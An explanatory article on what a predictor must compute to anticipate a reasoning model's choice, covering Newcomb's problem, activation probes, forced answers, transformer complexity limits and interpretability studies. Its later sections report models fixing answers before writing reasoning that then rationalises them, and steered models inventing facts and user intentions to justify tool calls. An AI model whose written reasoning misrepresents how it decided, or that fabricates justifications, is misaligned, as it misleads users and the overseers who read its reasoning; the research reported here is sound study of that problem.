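# What a predictor must simulate to anticipate a reasoning model's choice

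## How a reasoning model reaches a choice and what it means to predict it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning, often thousands of tokens of it, before it gives its answer or takes its action. Researchers study choices such as whether the model complies with a request or refuses it, whether it calls a software tool or replies directly, and whether it invites a job applicant to interview. Someone who wants to know the choice in advance could run the whole process. Shorter methods may exist, but researchers disagree about how much of the process a predictor can skip. The answer also matters for an old problem in decision theory, where what an agent ought to do seems to depend on a prediction that somebody has already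 made.

### From prompt to choice

The basic operation is the forward pass, or single pass. The network takes the text so far, runs it once through its fixed number of layers, and yields probabilities for the next token. Since the number of layers never changes, one pass can do only a bounded amount of step-by-step work, however hard the question. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this draw is sampling), appends it to the text, and starts another pass on the longer text. In a reasoning model the prompt ends with a marker that opens the reasoning. The loop runs until the model produces a marker that closes it, and then carries on through the final answer. *AdaptThink* (2025) writes the probability of a whole response y, m tokens long, to a prompt x as a product:

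P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each token depends on the prompt and every token already written. A rollout is one complete run, from the prompt through the written reasoning to the final choice.

From one rollout to the next, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt and the sampling settings all stay the same. Only the random draws differ. The settings control how random the draws are. A low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, and a top-p value of 0.95 restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A token that comes out differently early on changes the input to every later pass, so two rollouts from one prompt can diverge within a sentence and end in different choices. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had Qwen3-8B, a small model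 with public weights, decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, and ran it 100 times on each prompt. They picked out eight prompts on which the answer varied, and on those "yes" came up 46.3% of the time on average. (They went looking for variable prompts, so the figure is no guide to how common such prompts are.)

Output usually still varies at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the most probable token. An engineering post, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces the cause to rounding. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions affects the total. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders gave 102 different results. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. The forward pass is deterministic given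 everything the server is handling at that moment, but a user controls only one request in the batch.

What a prompt and its settings fix, then, is a choice distribution: the probabilities of each final choice over all rollouts. If r stands for a possible reasoning text and c for a choice,

P(c | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(c | x, r)

The sum runs over every text the model could write before choosing. Nobody can compute it, and Macar and colleagues call fully specifying the distribution over reasoning texts intractable. Still, one choice may dominate the sum, and the model's internal state may already lean toward that choice before the model writes any reasoning. This leaning, read from either the internal state or an immediate answer, is the single-pass disposition.

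### Newcomb's problem

In 1960, the physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle about predicted choices. A player faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would leave the clear box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

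| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents can no longer change, so taking both pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. The argument for taking one box treats 99% as the chance that the forecast matches the choice. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The same calculation favours one box whenever the forecasts are right more than 50.05% of the time.

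How the predictor works may matter more than how often it is right. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, show that the arguments for taking one box and for taking both assume different games. In one game the player sets the choice independently of the forecast, and in the other the predictor sets how the forecast depends on the choice. Both cannot hold at once. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory holds that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of the function it computes, because a predictor with an accurate model of that function will arrive at the same output. They call this link subjunctive dependence. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that a predictor could do better than chance by knowing only whether the player is Scottish or English, without running anything like the player's algorithm. On its most natural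 reading, the theory would then recommend taking both boxes, which is not what its inventors wanted.

People can build several kinds of predictors for a reasoning model and test how accurate they are, whereas with a human player the puzzle simply assumes that a predictor exists. Some versions of the puzzle also leave the opaque box empty if the predictor foresees that the player will decide at random, which is not unusual for a model run with sampling.

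### Methods of prediction, from least of the model to most

| Method | What the target model runs | What the predictor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt text | Nothing | A guess from the wording |
| Probe on the state after the prompt | One forward pass | A score for each choice |
| Immediate answer | One pass per token of a short answer | A choice made without reasoning |
| Self-prediction | A separate question and its answer | The model's own forecast |
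| Partial rollout with a forced answer | Some of the reasoning, then an answer | The choice as it stands at the cut |
| One full rollout | Everything, once | One draw from the choice distribution |
| Many rollouts | Everything, tens or hundreds of times | An estimate of the choice distribution |

Predicting a model's choice from the prompt requires a record of the model's past choices to learn from, but no access to the model itself. The predictor can be a simple classifier that counts words, or it can be a different language model, in which case the method is called cross-model prediction.

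A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity, such as the coming choice, from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, saved the activations of two open models just before the first reasoning token and recorded whether each rollout ended in a tool call. They fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The probe predicts a tool call if the probability is 0.5 or above. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simpler method. It averages the activations for the "yes" cases and for the "no" cases, subtracts one average from the other, and scores a new case by how closely its activations point in the direction of the difference. *Mechanistic Evidence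 for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probe tests whether information is present in the activations, independently of whether the model uses it, so neither procedure shows what the model does with the information.

To get an immediate answer from a Qwen3 model, the software inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, and the model has learned in training to respond directly after it (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of models that take images and video as input, compared an empty reasoning block with the developers' switch for turning reasoning off. The two prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models, but Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with the empty block than with the switch, so their immediate answers depend on which method is used.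 An answer given with reasoning turned off may also not be immediate. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), subtitled "LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To", ran GPT-5.4 at reasoning effort "none" and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview at "minimal" in its no-reasoning conditions.

In self-prediction, someone describes the situation to the model and asks what it would choose. Its place in the order is a little arbitrary, because a one-word forecast takes about as much computation as an immediate answer, but a model that reasons at length before forecasting may write as much as it would when making the choice.

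A forced answer is the one a model gives when someone cuts off its reasoning and makes it choose at once. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. They truncated the reasoning at a given step, added a prompt asking for the final choice, and read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. They also gave the truncated text to a probe and to a second model, which could reply "N/A" if the text did not yet point to an answer. *S1Arena-MM* cuts the reasoning after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, which puts immediate and forced answers on one scale. When the choice is whether to refuse a request, no single letter's probability shows the choice, so Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used full replies instead in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They sampled eight reasoning texts per prompt, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%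 of its length, and had the model write eight replies from every cut. Four classifier models then labeled each reply as a refusal or not.

Models can usually still answer when their reasoning is interrupted. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this ability as a by-product of training one model to respond both with and without reasoning. Sometimes interrupting the reasoning is the only way to get a choice. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that never ended their reasoning on a non-trivial fraction of prompts, so the evaluators set the serving software to stop it after 32,000 tokens.

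A full rollout includes the whole process, but it is only one sample, and the model's actual choice will come from a different one. Repeated rollouts give an estimate of how often the model makes a given choice, with a margin of error. Ri and colleagues used 32 runs per prompt to compare a model's decisions with and without reasoning. If the true rate is near one half, 32 runs give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the 100 runs that Macar and colleagues used give 5.

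### How to score a prediction

Accuracy, the share of choices that a predictor gets right, means little without the base rate, the share that the most common choice makes up. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, complies with 880 and refuses 120. A predictor that always answers "comply" is right 880 times without using any information about the requests. A second predictor is right 900 times, which is 90% accuracy but only 20 fewer errors than the constant guess makes. If it correctly predicts all 880 compliances and 20 of the refusals, it still misses 100 of the 120 refusals, and the refusals may be what its owner wanted to know about. If the model had refused half the requests, the constant guess would have been right only 50% of the time, and 90% accuracy would have been a large improvement.

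Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a predictor's accuracy on each of the two kinds of case. The constant guess scores 50%, and the second predictor scores (100% + 16.7%) / 2, or about 58%. In the main benchmark that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, calling a tool is the correct action in about 57% of the examples. If the models' own choices split in roughly the same way, a constant guess would be right only about 57% of the time.

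Many probing studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked positive case gets a higher score than a randomly picked negative one. Suppose a probe gives two refusals the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and three compliances 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The refusal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of how common positive cases are. Turning the ranking into predictions requires a threshold, the score above which the probe predicts refusal. If researchers choose the threshold on the same cases they report, the probe looks more accurate than it is. Ri and colleagues avoided this by choosing each threshold on four-fifths of the data and applying it to the remaining fifth.

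A probe can beat the base rate by relying on the wording of the prompt alone. In the tool-calling benchmark, for instance, some prompts offer no tools. A classifier with no access to the model could learn to predict "no tool call" for those prompts, and a probe that scores well on them may have learned the same pattern. A comparison with a classifier that sees only the prompt text is more informative, because any improvement the probe makes over that classifier is evidence about the model's own processing. Published controls do not always make this comparison. Ri and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that saw only the first token the model generated, which did little better than chance. This rules out the possibility that the first token reveals the choice, but it does not show how well the prompt text alone would predict it.

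Random sampling also limits how accurate a predictor can be. If a model refuses a certain request in 70% of its rollouts, a predictor that cannot see the random draws can expect to predict individual rollouts correctly at most 70% of the time.

### Three views of what a predictor needs

One view is that nothing shorter can do what the written reasoning does, so a predictor has to run it to the end. Esakkiraja et al. and Ri et al. offer evidence for a second view, that the model's state after one pass over the prompt already shows the choice in most cases. A third view, the closest to that of Macar et al., is that the prompt determines only the probability of each choice, and that a predictor needs many runs to estimate these probabilities.

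## The case that a predictor must run the full reasoning

The idea that nobody can know a choice without going through the deliberation behind it is older than reasoning models. Most arguments for it come from debates about human free will, where writers wanted to explain how a decision fixed in advance by the laws of physics could still surprise even the person making it. A more recent argument comes from mathematical work on the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

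### Choices that can depend on anything

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) imagines a player in Newcomb's problem who decides based on whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an even or an odd number of letters. A predictor can't anticipate this player's choice without knowing about the friend. The player could have used any other fact instead, so a predictor that can handle every case must know everything about the player that could affect the decision.

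Aaronson calls the prediction task "you-complete". In complexity theory, a problem is complete for a class if anyone who can solve it can also solve every other problem in the class. The analogy works because a player can turn any yes-or-no question about themselves into a choice of boxes, by resolving to take one box if the answer is yes. Anyone who could predict the choice under every such resolution could answer every such question. It seems to Aaronson, therefore, that a reliable predictor must have a simulation "so detailed as to constitute another copy of you".

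Anyone who has a reasoning model's weights can run a copy of it, but the model may pick the basis for its choice while it is writing. For example, 400 tokens in, it could decide to choose based on whether a number it has just computed is odd or even. A predictor who stops running the copy before that point doesn't yet know what the choice will depend on.

When Aaronson (2005) put a version of the argument on his blog, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the first commenter doubted that predicting someone's behavior requires complete emulation. A player could base the choice on a friend's name, but usually doesn't. Most people have a settled opinion about Newcomb's problem or follow their first instinct, and a predictor can learn either without copying the person. Aaronson grants much of this in the 2013 essay, noting that crude pattern-matching can predict which key a person will press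 next about 70% of the time, and that it is easy to do better than chance.

An accuracy of 70% is also enough for Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing pays more on average once accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The puzzle therefore arises with predictors that contain nothing like a copy of the player.

Aaronson can still say that the 70% accuracy depends on the player continuing to behave as before. A person who learns that a program is predicting their key presses from earlier ones can start taking each press from the digits of pi, and the program's past accuracy is then no guide to how well it will predict. His argument supports the claim that nothing short of a copy of the player can be guaranteed to predict correctly whatever basis the player might use for choosing. It gives no reason to think that players are hard to predict when they choose in their usual way.

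### A decider that does the opposite of its forecast

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) replaces the intuition with a proof. He uses "decider" for anything that takes in a yes-or-no problem and returns an answer, and he treats each decider as a computer program. Every decider has a time limit, T, which grows with the length of the program and of the problem. If the decider hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as no. A cap on reasoning tokens, like the 32,000 that the evaluators of the small Qwen models had to impose, works in much the same way.

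The proof adapts a method that Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. It goes as follows.

1. List all the deciders and number them. Number the problems too, so that it makes sense to give decider 7 problem 7.
2. Suppose that somebody has a general predictor, a program that takes the number of any decider and the number of any problem and works out, within the time limit, what that decider will answer.
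3. Build a new decider that uses this predictor. When it receives problem k, it runs the predictor to find out what decider k would answer to problem k, and then gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the new decider also finishes within the limit.
4. The new decider is a program like the others, so it has a number on the list. Give it the problem with that same number. It runs the predictor on itself, gets a forecast of its own answer, and answers the opposite.

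The forecast is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor forecasts every decider correctly. A table shows why the new decider can't be one the predictor already gets right. The entries on the diagonal are in bold.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Decider 3 | No | Yes | **No** |
| New decider | No | No | Yes |

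The new decider disagrees with decider 1 on problem 1, with decider 2 on problem 2, and so on down the table. Its answers therefore match no row, however long the table is, even though the full table was supposed to contain a row for every decider.

Any general method for predicting deciders must therefore, for some decisions, take longer than the deciders' time limit. Lloyd states the result in nearly these words. The result is compatible with a predictor that reaches the answer before almost every decider. Slower general predictors exist. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a program can compute the reversed answers in time proportional to the square of the time limit, T, so if the limit is 1,000 steps, on the order of a million steps is enough.

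Elsewhere in the paper Lloyd goes further and claims that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance has to put in at least as much effort as the decider did. The proof doesn't support that, and his own examples count against it. A thermostat is a decider by his definition, and he says that people can predict it completely. In an appendix he recalls years of lunches with his wife at the same restaurant, where he studied the menu for a long time and felt that anything was possible, but always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as she knew he would.

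An obvious objection is that the decider in the proof is contrived, because it needs the predictor's program and enough time to run it. A reasoning model deciding whether to refuse a request normally has no access to the probe used on it. The proof also doesn't apply to a predictor with far more computing time than the decider, because the decider would reach its time limit before the forecast was ready. Lloyd accepts something close to this when he allows that a neuroscientist watching a person's neural signals might accurately predict a decision before the person knows it.

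Access is much less of a problem when a decider tries to forecast itself. Lloyd extends the proof to deciders that can simulate other programs, themselves included, and finds that they can't answer every question about their own decisions within the time they have for deciding. In his phrase, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." A reasoning model therefore can't have a method of self-prediction that is both always right and always quicker than making the choice. It may still have one that is usually right. (Agents that can run their predictor's program and act on the result raise a separate question for decision theory, which comes up later.)

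### What a slow predictor has to contain

Lloyd's theorem is about speed, so a predictor with plenty of time can use any method without violating it. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, ask what a successful predictor must contain, no matter how long it takes.

Krumm and Müller describe an emotional cook, John Smith, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan his apartment, including his brain, and start a simulation to find out what he will cook. They don't know how long it will take, so they lock the computer in a safe. If it finishes before breakfast, they can show John a forecast. If it finishes afterward, they can show him that the previous night's data already settled what he would cook. Krumm and Müller think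 whether John chose freely depends on whether the computer had to go through something corresponding to his thoughts of his wife, and they argue that it can't depend on whether the simulation finished before or after breakfast.

A process has computational sourcehood if reproducing its outputs typically requires an almost exact step-by-step simulation of everything functionally relevant in it. Stephen Wolfram's older idea of computational irreducibility is that some processes have no shortcuts. Sourcehood is stronger because it also rules out longer computations that reach the right output by unrelated means. If John has it, an accurate predictor of his breakfasts will typically contain a second instance of the thinking that produces them.

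Krumm and Müller expect sourcehood to be common because of how universal Turing machines seem to work. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine, plus an input, and produces the output that the other machine would have produced. The textbook design looks up the rule that the other machine would apply next, applies it to a copy of that machine's tape, and repeats. At the end of each cycle, the complete state of the simulated machine can be read from the universal machine. Krumm and Müller find it extremely hard to imagine how a universal machine could work otherwise, apart from rare exceptions. They conjecture that every universal machine simulates most other machines step by step.

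Krumm and Müller were not able to prove the claim, and much of their paper consists of counterexamples to their own attempts at stating it. One is a machine that, given an input of 10 symbols, computes the 1,024th prime number, ignores it, and halts with no output. A universal machine could have a built-in list of such machines and skip the calculation whenever it recognizes one. Another problem is how to tell whether a simulation is taking place. If a machine counts as simulating John whenever some function can extract John's state from the machine's state, then a machine that only counts seconds qualifies, because a powerful enough function could compute John's state from the number of seconds. Requiring a simple function doesn't help, because a universal machine could simulate John faithfully but keep nearly all of its tape encrypted, so that no simple function could read it. Their last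 version requires similar states of the simulated machine to correspond to similar states of the simulating one, but they leave open what "similar" should mean.

Even a proof of the conjecture might establish little about a single agent. A universal machine must reproduce every program's output on every input without error, which is far more than is needed to predict one model's refusals. Krumm and Müller acknowledge that any particular machine may need step-by-step simulation on many universal machines but perhaps not on all, so some predictor might be able to anticipate the agent in question without simulating every step.

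Still, the wasteful machine is a helpful comparison for reasoning models. A predictor can skip the machine's calculation because the prime never affects the output and the predictor's builder knew that. If a model's written reasoning also has no effect on its choice, a predictor can leave it out. If the model works out its choice in the text, a predictor that skips the text needs another way to work out the choice, and sourcehood would mean that there usually isn't one. Researchers can test which case applies by cutting off or editing the reasoning, and the result doesn't follow from the conjecture.

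### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The arguments from Aaronson, Lloyd, and Krumm and Müller apply to any kind of agent. The argument from transformer theory is specific to language models and directly addresses the difference between processing a prompt in one pass and writing thousands of tokens.

A transformer processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Theorists compare such a network with a circuit of logic gates. The relevant class of problems, TC⁰, contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input and the longest path stays the same length however long the input gets. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding up a long list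 of numbers is in TC⁰. The larger class P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this and later work. In the table, n is the length of the prompt.

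| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, and nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The limits in the top two rows hold whatever weights the network has. They assume a fixed number of layers and numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the length, around 20 bits for a million tokens. (Merrill and Sabharwal placed the log n case in a somewhat larger class, and the survey gives the tighter bound.) *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the precision is constant, as it is in practice, a transformer that writes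 no chain of thought can solve only problems in a still smaller class, which lacks MAJORITY gates.

The abilities in the lower two rows rest on more idealized assumptions. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each attention head (the part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens) averages equally over some set of tokens and ignores the rest, whereas real models give every token some weight. The construction also assumes that a position can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself, and that a layer can normalize a selected part of its input. They prove only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

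The argument also depends on TC⁰ being strictly smaller than P. Most complexity theorists believe it is, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open.

### Two hundred permutations

Suppose a model facing Newcomb's problem has 200 permutations of five items in its prompt. Its rule is to take one box if the first item ends in first place after all 200 are applied in order, and both boxes otherwise. Each permutation is written as five digits, where the first gives the new place of whatever was in place 1, the second gives the new place of whatever was in place 2, and so on. A model with room to write can track the item's place through the series.

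| Step | Permutation | Item's place before | Item's place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 1 2 5 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 4 5 1 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 3 4 1 2 | 5 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 200 | 4 1 5 2 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each step is a trivial lookup, and in this case the model takes one box. The task requires remembering only a single digit, so it belongs in the third row of the earlier table, and the model can complete it by writing a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list.

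Without written steps, a model probably can't do the task for lists of unlimited length. Li and colleagues say that composing permutations of five items is widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. Following only the first item is just as hard in this respect. A circuit that could do it could relabel the items so that each takes a turn as the first, run all five cases in parallel, and learn whether every item ends up where it began, which is the conjectured hard problem. The same limit applies to a probe, because a TC⁰ circuit can also compute the probe's weighted sum and threshold, and to an immediate answer of a few tokens.

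If the permutations are random and independent, a predictor that misses even one of the 200 has no information about where the item will end up, because the missing permutation could send it to any of the five places with equal probability. Such a predictor can do no better than always forecasting two boxes. This forecast is right 80% of the time, since the item finishes in first place in only one case out of five, but it means the predictor never puts the million in the opaque box.

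The example uses only 200 permutations, though. TC⁰ describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a network of fixed size can handle inputs up to some length. A predictor can also combine permutations in pairs, reducing 200 to 100, then 50, and so on down to 1. That takes eight rounds of parallel work, and 200,000 permutations would take only 18. Current models have dozens of layers, so a model with the right weights might process the whole list in one pass. It would then reach the right answer without computing where the item stands after step 3, which would count against the view that a predictor has to follow the agent's own steps.

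Harder examples don't allow this. In the circuit value problem, the prompt gives a circuit of logic gates and its inputs, and the model must work out whether the output is 1. Nobody knows a general way to reduce a circuit 200 layers deep to a few rounds of parallel work, and a method that worked at every size would make the same reduction possible for every other problem in P. Li and colleagues trained transformers on this problem, permutation composition, repeated squaring, and modular addition, which is in TC⁰. One layer was enough for the simplest version of modular addition. On the other three tasks, transformers that answered directly needed a great many layers or failed, while transformers that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers. A model that one-boxes only if a deep circuit outputs 1 is therefore a safer example than the permutations,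 though it is harder to read.

A predictor of either model still doesn't have to run the model. A ten-line program can look up 200 permutations in far less time than a language model takes to produce one token. The program does the serial calculation that the choice depends on and skips everything else the network does. So the theory supports the weaker claim that a predictor must do this serial work by some means, rather than run the full reasoning.

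Even the ten-line program would give only the *correct* answer, which may differ from the model's. If the model gets each lookup right 99.9% of the time, about 18% of its rollouts will contain at least one error, which the program won't predict.

### Worst cases and ordinary choices

People who doubt that prediction requires the full reasoning usually reply that these are worst-case results. Lloyd proves that some decision defeats any fast predictor, and the theory of transformers concerns problems that no single pass can solve at every length. A model's decision to comply with a request, call a tool or invite an applicant to interview may have nothing to do with such problems.

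Most of this is right. A classifier that counts words could predict many refusals, because many refused requests contain alarming words. None of the theorems gives reason to think the typical choice is harder to predict than that. The theorems also concern growth rates, which can mislead at the input sizes that matter. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient and one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, although the first would be much faster in practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the formal results to the behavior of trained models is a central challenge for their field.

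The permutation example, however, is hard for typical lists as well as worst-case ones. Someone can insert a random permutation followed by its inverse between each permutation in a list and the next, then merge each inserted permutation with its neighbor, which makes the list look random without changing the overall result. Someone with a method that is right on 99.9% of random lists could therefore solve any list by disguising it this way many times and taking the majority answer. So if no TC⁰ method solves every list, none solves 99.9% of random ones either. It is unclear whether models' choices ever depend on tasks of this kind.

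Some choices plausibly depend on the result of long serial reasoning. A coding agent may accept a change only if it finds no error after tracing the program line by line in its reasoning, which is a highly serial task. A single sentence in a prompt can also create this dependence by telling the model to base its choice on the result of a long calculation. A probe's accuracy on ordinary choices is no evidence that it would work on these. If a model needs its written steps to get the result, a probe on its state after the prompt, before those steps are written, can detect only the model's guess.

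## The case that one pass over the prompt already shows the choice

Most choices that researchers study don't depend on a long calculation. For example, when a user asks about the weather and the prompt lists a weather tool, the model either calls the tool or replies without it. Some researchers think that a model has usually made such a choice by the time it has processed the prompt, and that its written reasoning mostly elaborates on the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues present evidence that reasoning models decide before they reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has fixed before it reasons. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also describes early decisions, but it tracks answers during the reasoning rather than before it. If models do settle choices before reasoning, a predictor needs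 only one forward pass over the prompt and a probe.

### Reading a tool call before the first reasoning token

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call has almost 4,000 requests, each with a list of tools that may be empty. Depending on the request, the right response is to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or explain that the tools can't help. The second benchmark combines two parts of BFCL, a public test of tool use. In one part the tools don't match the request, and in the other a tool plainly solves it. The probes had to predict what the model did, whether or not it matched the benchmark's correct answer.

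They trained separate probes at nine points, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning, and at regular intervals through the layers. Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The scores dropped sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The researchers suggest that starting to reason introduces uncertainty. The drop may instead occur because a probe reads the activations at one token, and a token in the middle of a sentence may mostly carry information about the next word.

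The early probe's prediction matched the one made at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time, and that later prediction almost always matched what the model did. On a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, early probes also scored well but agreed with the later prediction less often.

The researchers then changed the early signal to see whether the choice would follow, a technique called activation steering. They averaged the activations that preceded tool calls, subtracted the average of those that preceded other responses, and called the difference v. While the model ran, they replaced the activation h at one layer with

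h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. The experiments used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where larger activations required 10, 20 and 30. Each test used 100 examples that were not used to compute v. The table gives the share of choices that flipped at the weakest and strongest settings.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call → no tool call | No tool call → tool call |
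|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10% to 49% | 16% to 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6% to 26% | 11% to 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10% to 11% | 3% to 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9% to 58% | 29% to 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It flipped no choices at all.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play songs, but with steering it concludes that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how steering changed the responses, sorting the changes into six categories. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category in 58 cases. In 53 of those, the steered response had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

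### Answers fixed before "Let's think step by step"

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They write out reasoning when prompted, but they weren't trained as reasoning models. Each prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and a difference-of-means probe reads the activations at the colon. The probes were built from 500 examples per task and tested on another 500. The two answer options appeared in random order, so a probe couldn't score well by detecting a model's preference for option A.

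| Task | Question | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Does the sentence contain something from the wrong period? | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social Chemistry | Is the action acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sports Understanding | Is the sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical Deduction | Does the statement follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 |

These figures are for the layer that did best on the test examples, so they are slightly inflated. Overall, written reasoning improves accuracy the most on Logical Deduction, so the low scores there are to be expected if the models work out those answers in the text.

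On Anachronisms, the probe for the smallest Gemma model must be detecting something that also tracks the model's mistakes, not just the correct answer. The model is right only 77% of the time there, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would often fail to match its choices, yet the probe reaches 0.997.

Even when the probes can predict an answer before the reasoning begins, the reasoning can still change it. On Anachronisms, the probes predict the models' answers almost perfectly when nobody interferes. But when the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a subtly wrong version, between 52% and 78% of its originally correct answers flipped, depending on the model. The models' own reasoning rarely led away from the early answer.

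Probe scores for GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model in the study, were considerably lower than the other models' on every task except Anachronisms. The researchers hypothesize that reasoning models do most of the computation that determines an answer within the written reasoning. But the same model's tool calls were easy to predict from the start, which suggests that where the answer is determined depends on the choice.

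### What the prompt text gives away

Neither study compares its probes with a classifier that sees only the prompt text. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) makes this comparison for a different choice, in which Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and either speaks up, for instance to correct an error, or stays silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt got 0.631, a difference smaller than the variation between test runs. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

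The probes weren't simply too weak to find an early decision. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a copy of the model to output its decision immediately, and on that copy the same kind of probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, against 0.621 for the text classifier. In the reasoning version, an early probe could identify which of five kinds of gap the conversation contained about half the time, where chance is 20%. The model seems to have encoded the kind of situation at that point, but not a decision about how to respond.

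They also found a flaw in the data that would have made early probes look better. Many of the examples that called for silence came from ordinary background chat, while those that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios. A probe could therefore appear to read a decision when it was only telling the two sources apart. The 0.664 comes from a comparison that removes this difference. The BFCL benchmark in the tool-calling study also combines two sources, one for each correct action, so some of the AUROC there may come from recognizing the source.

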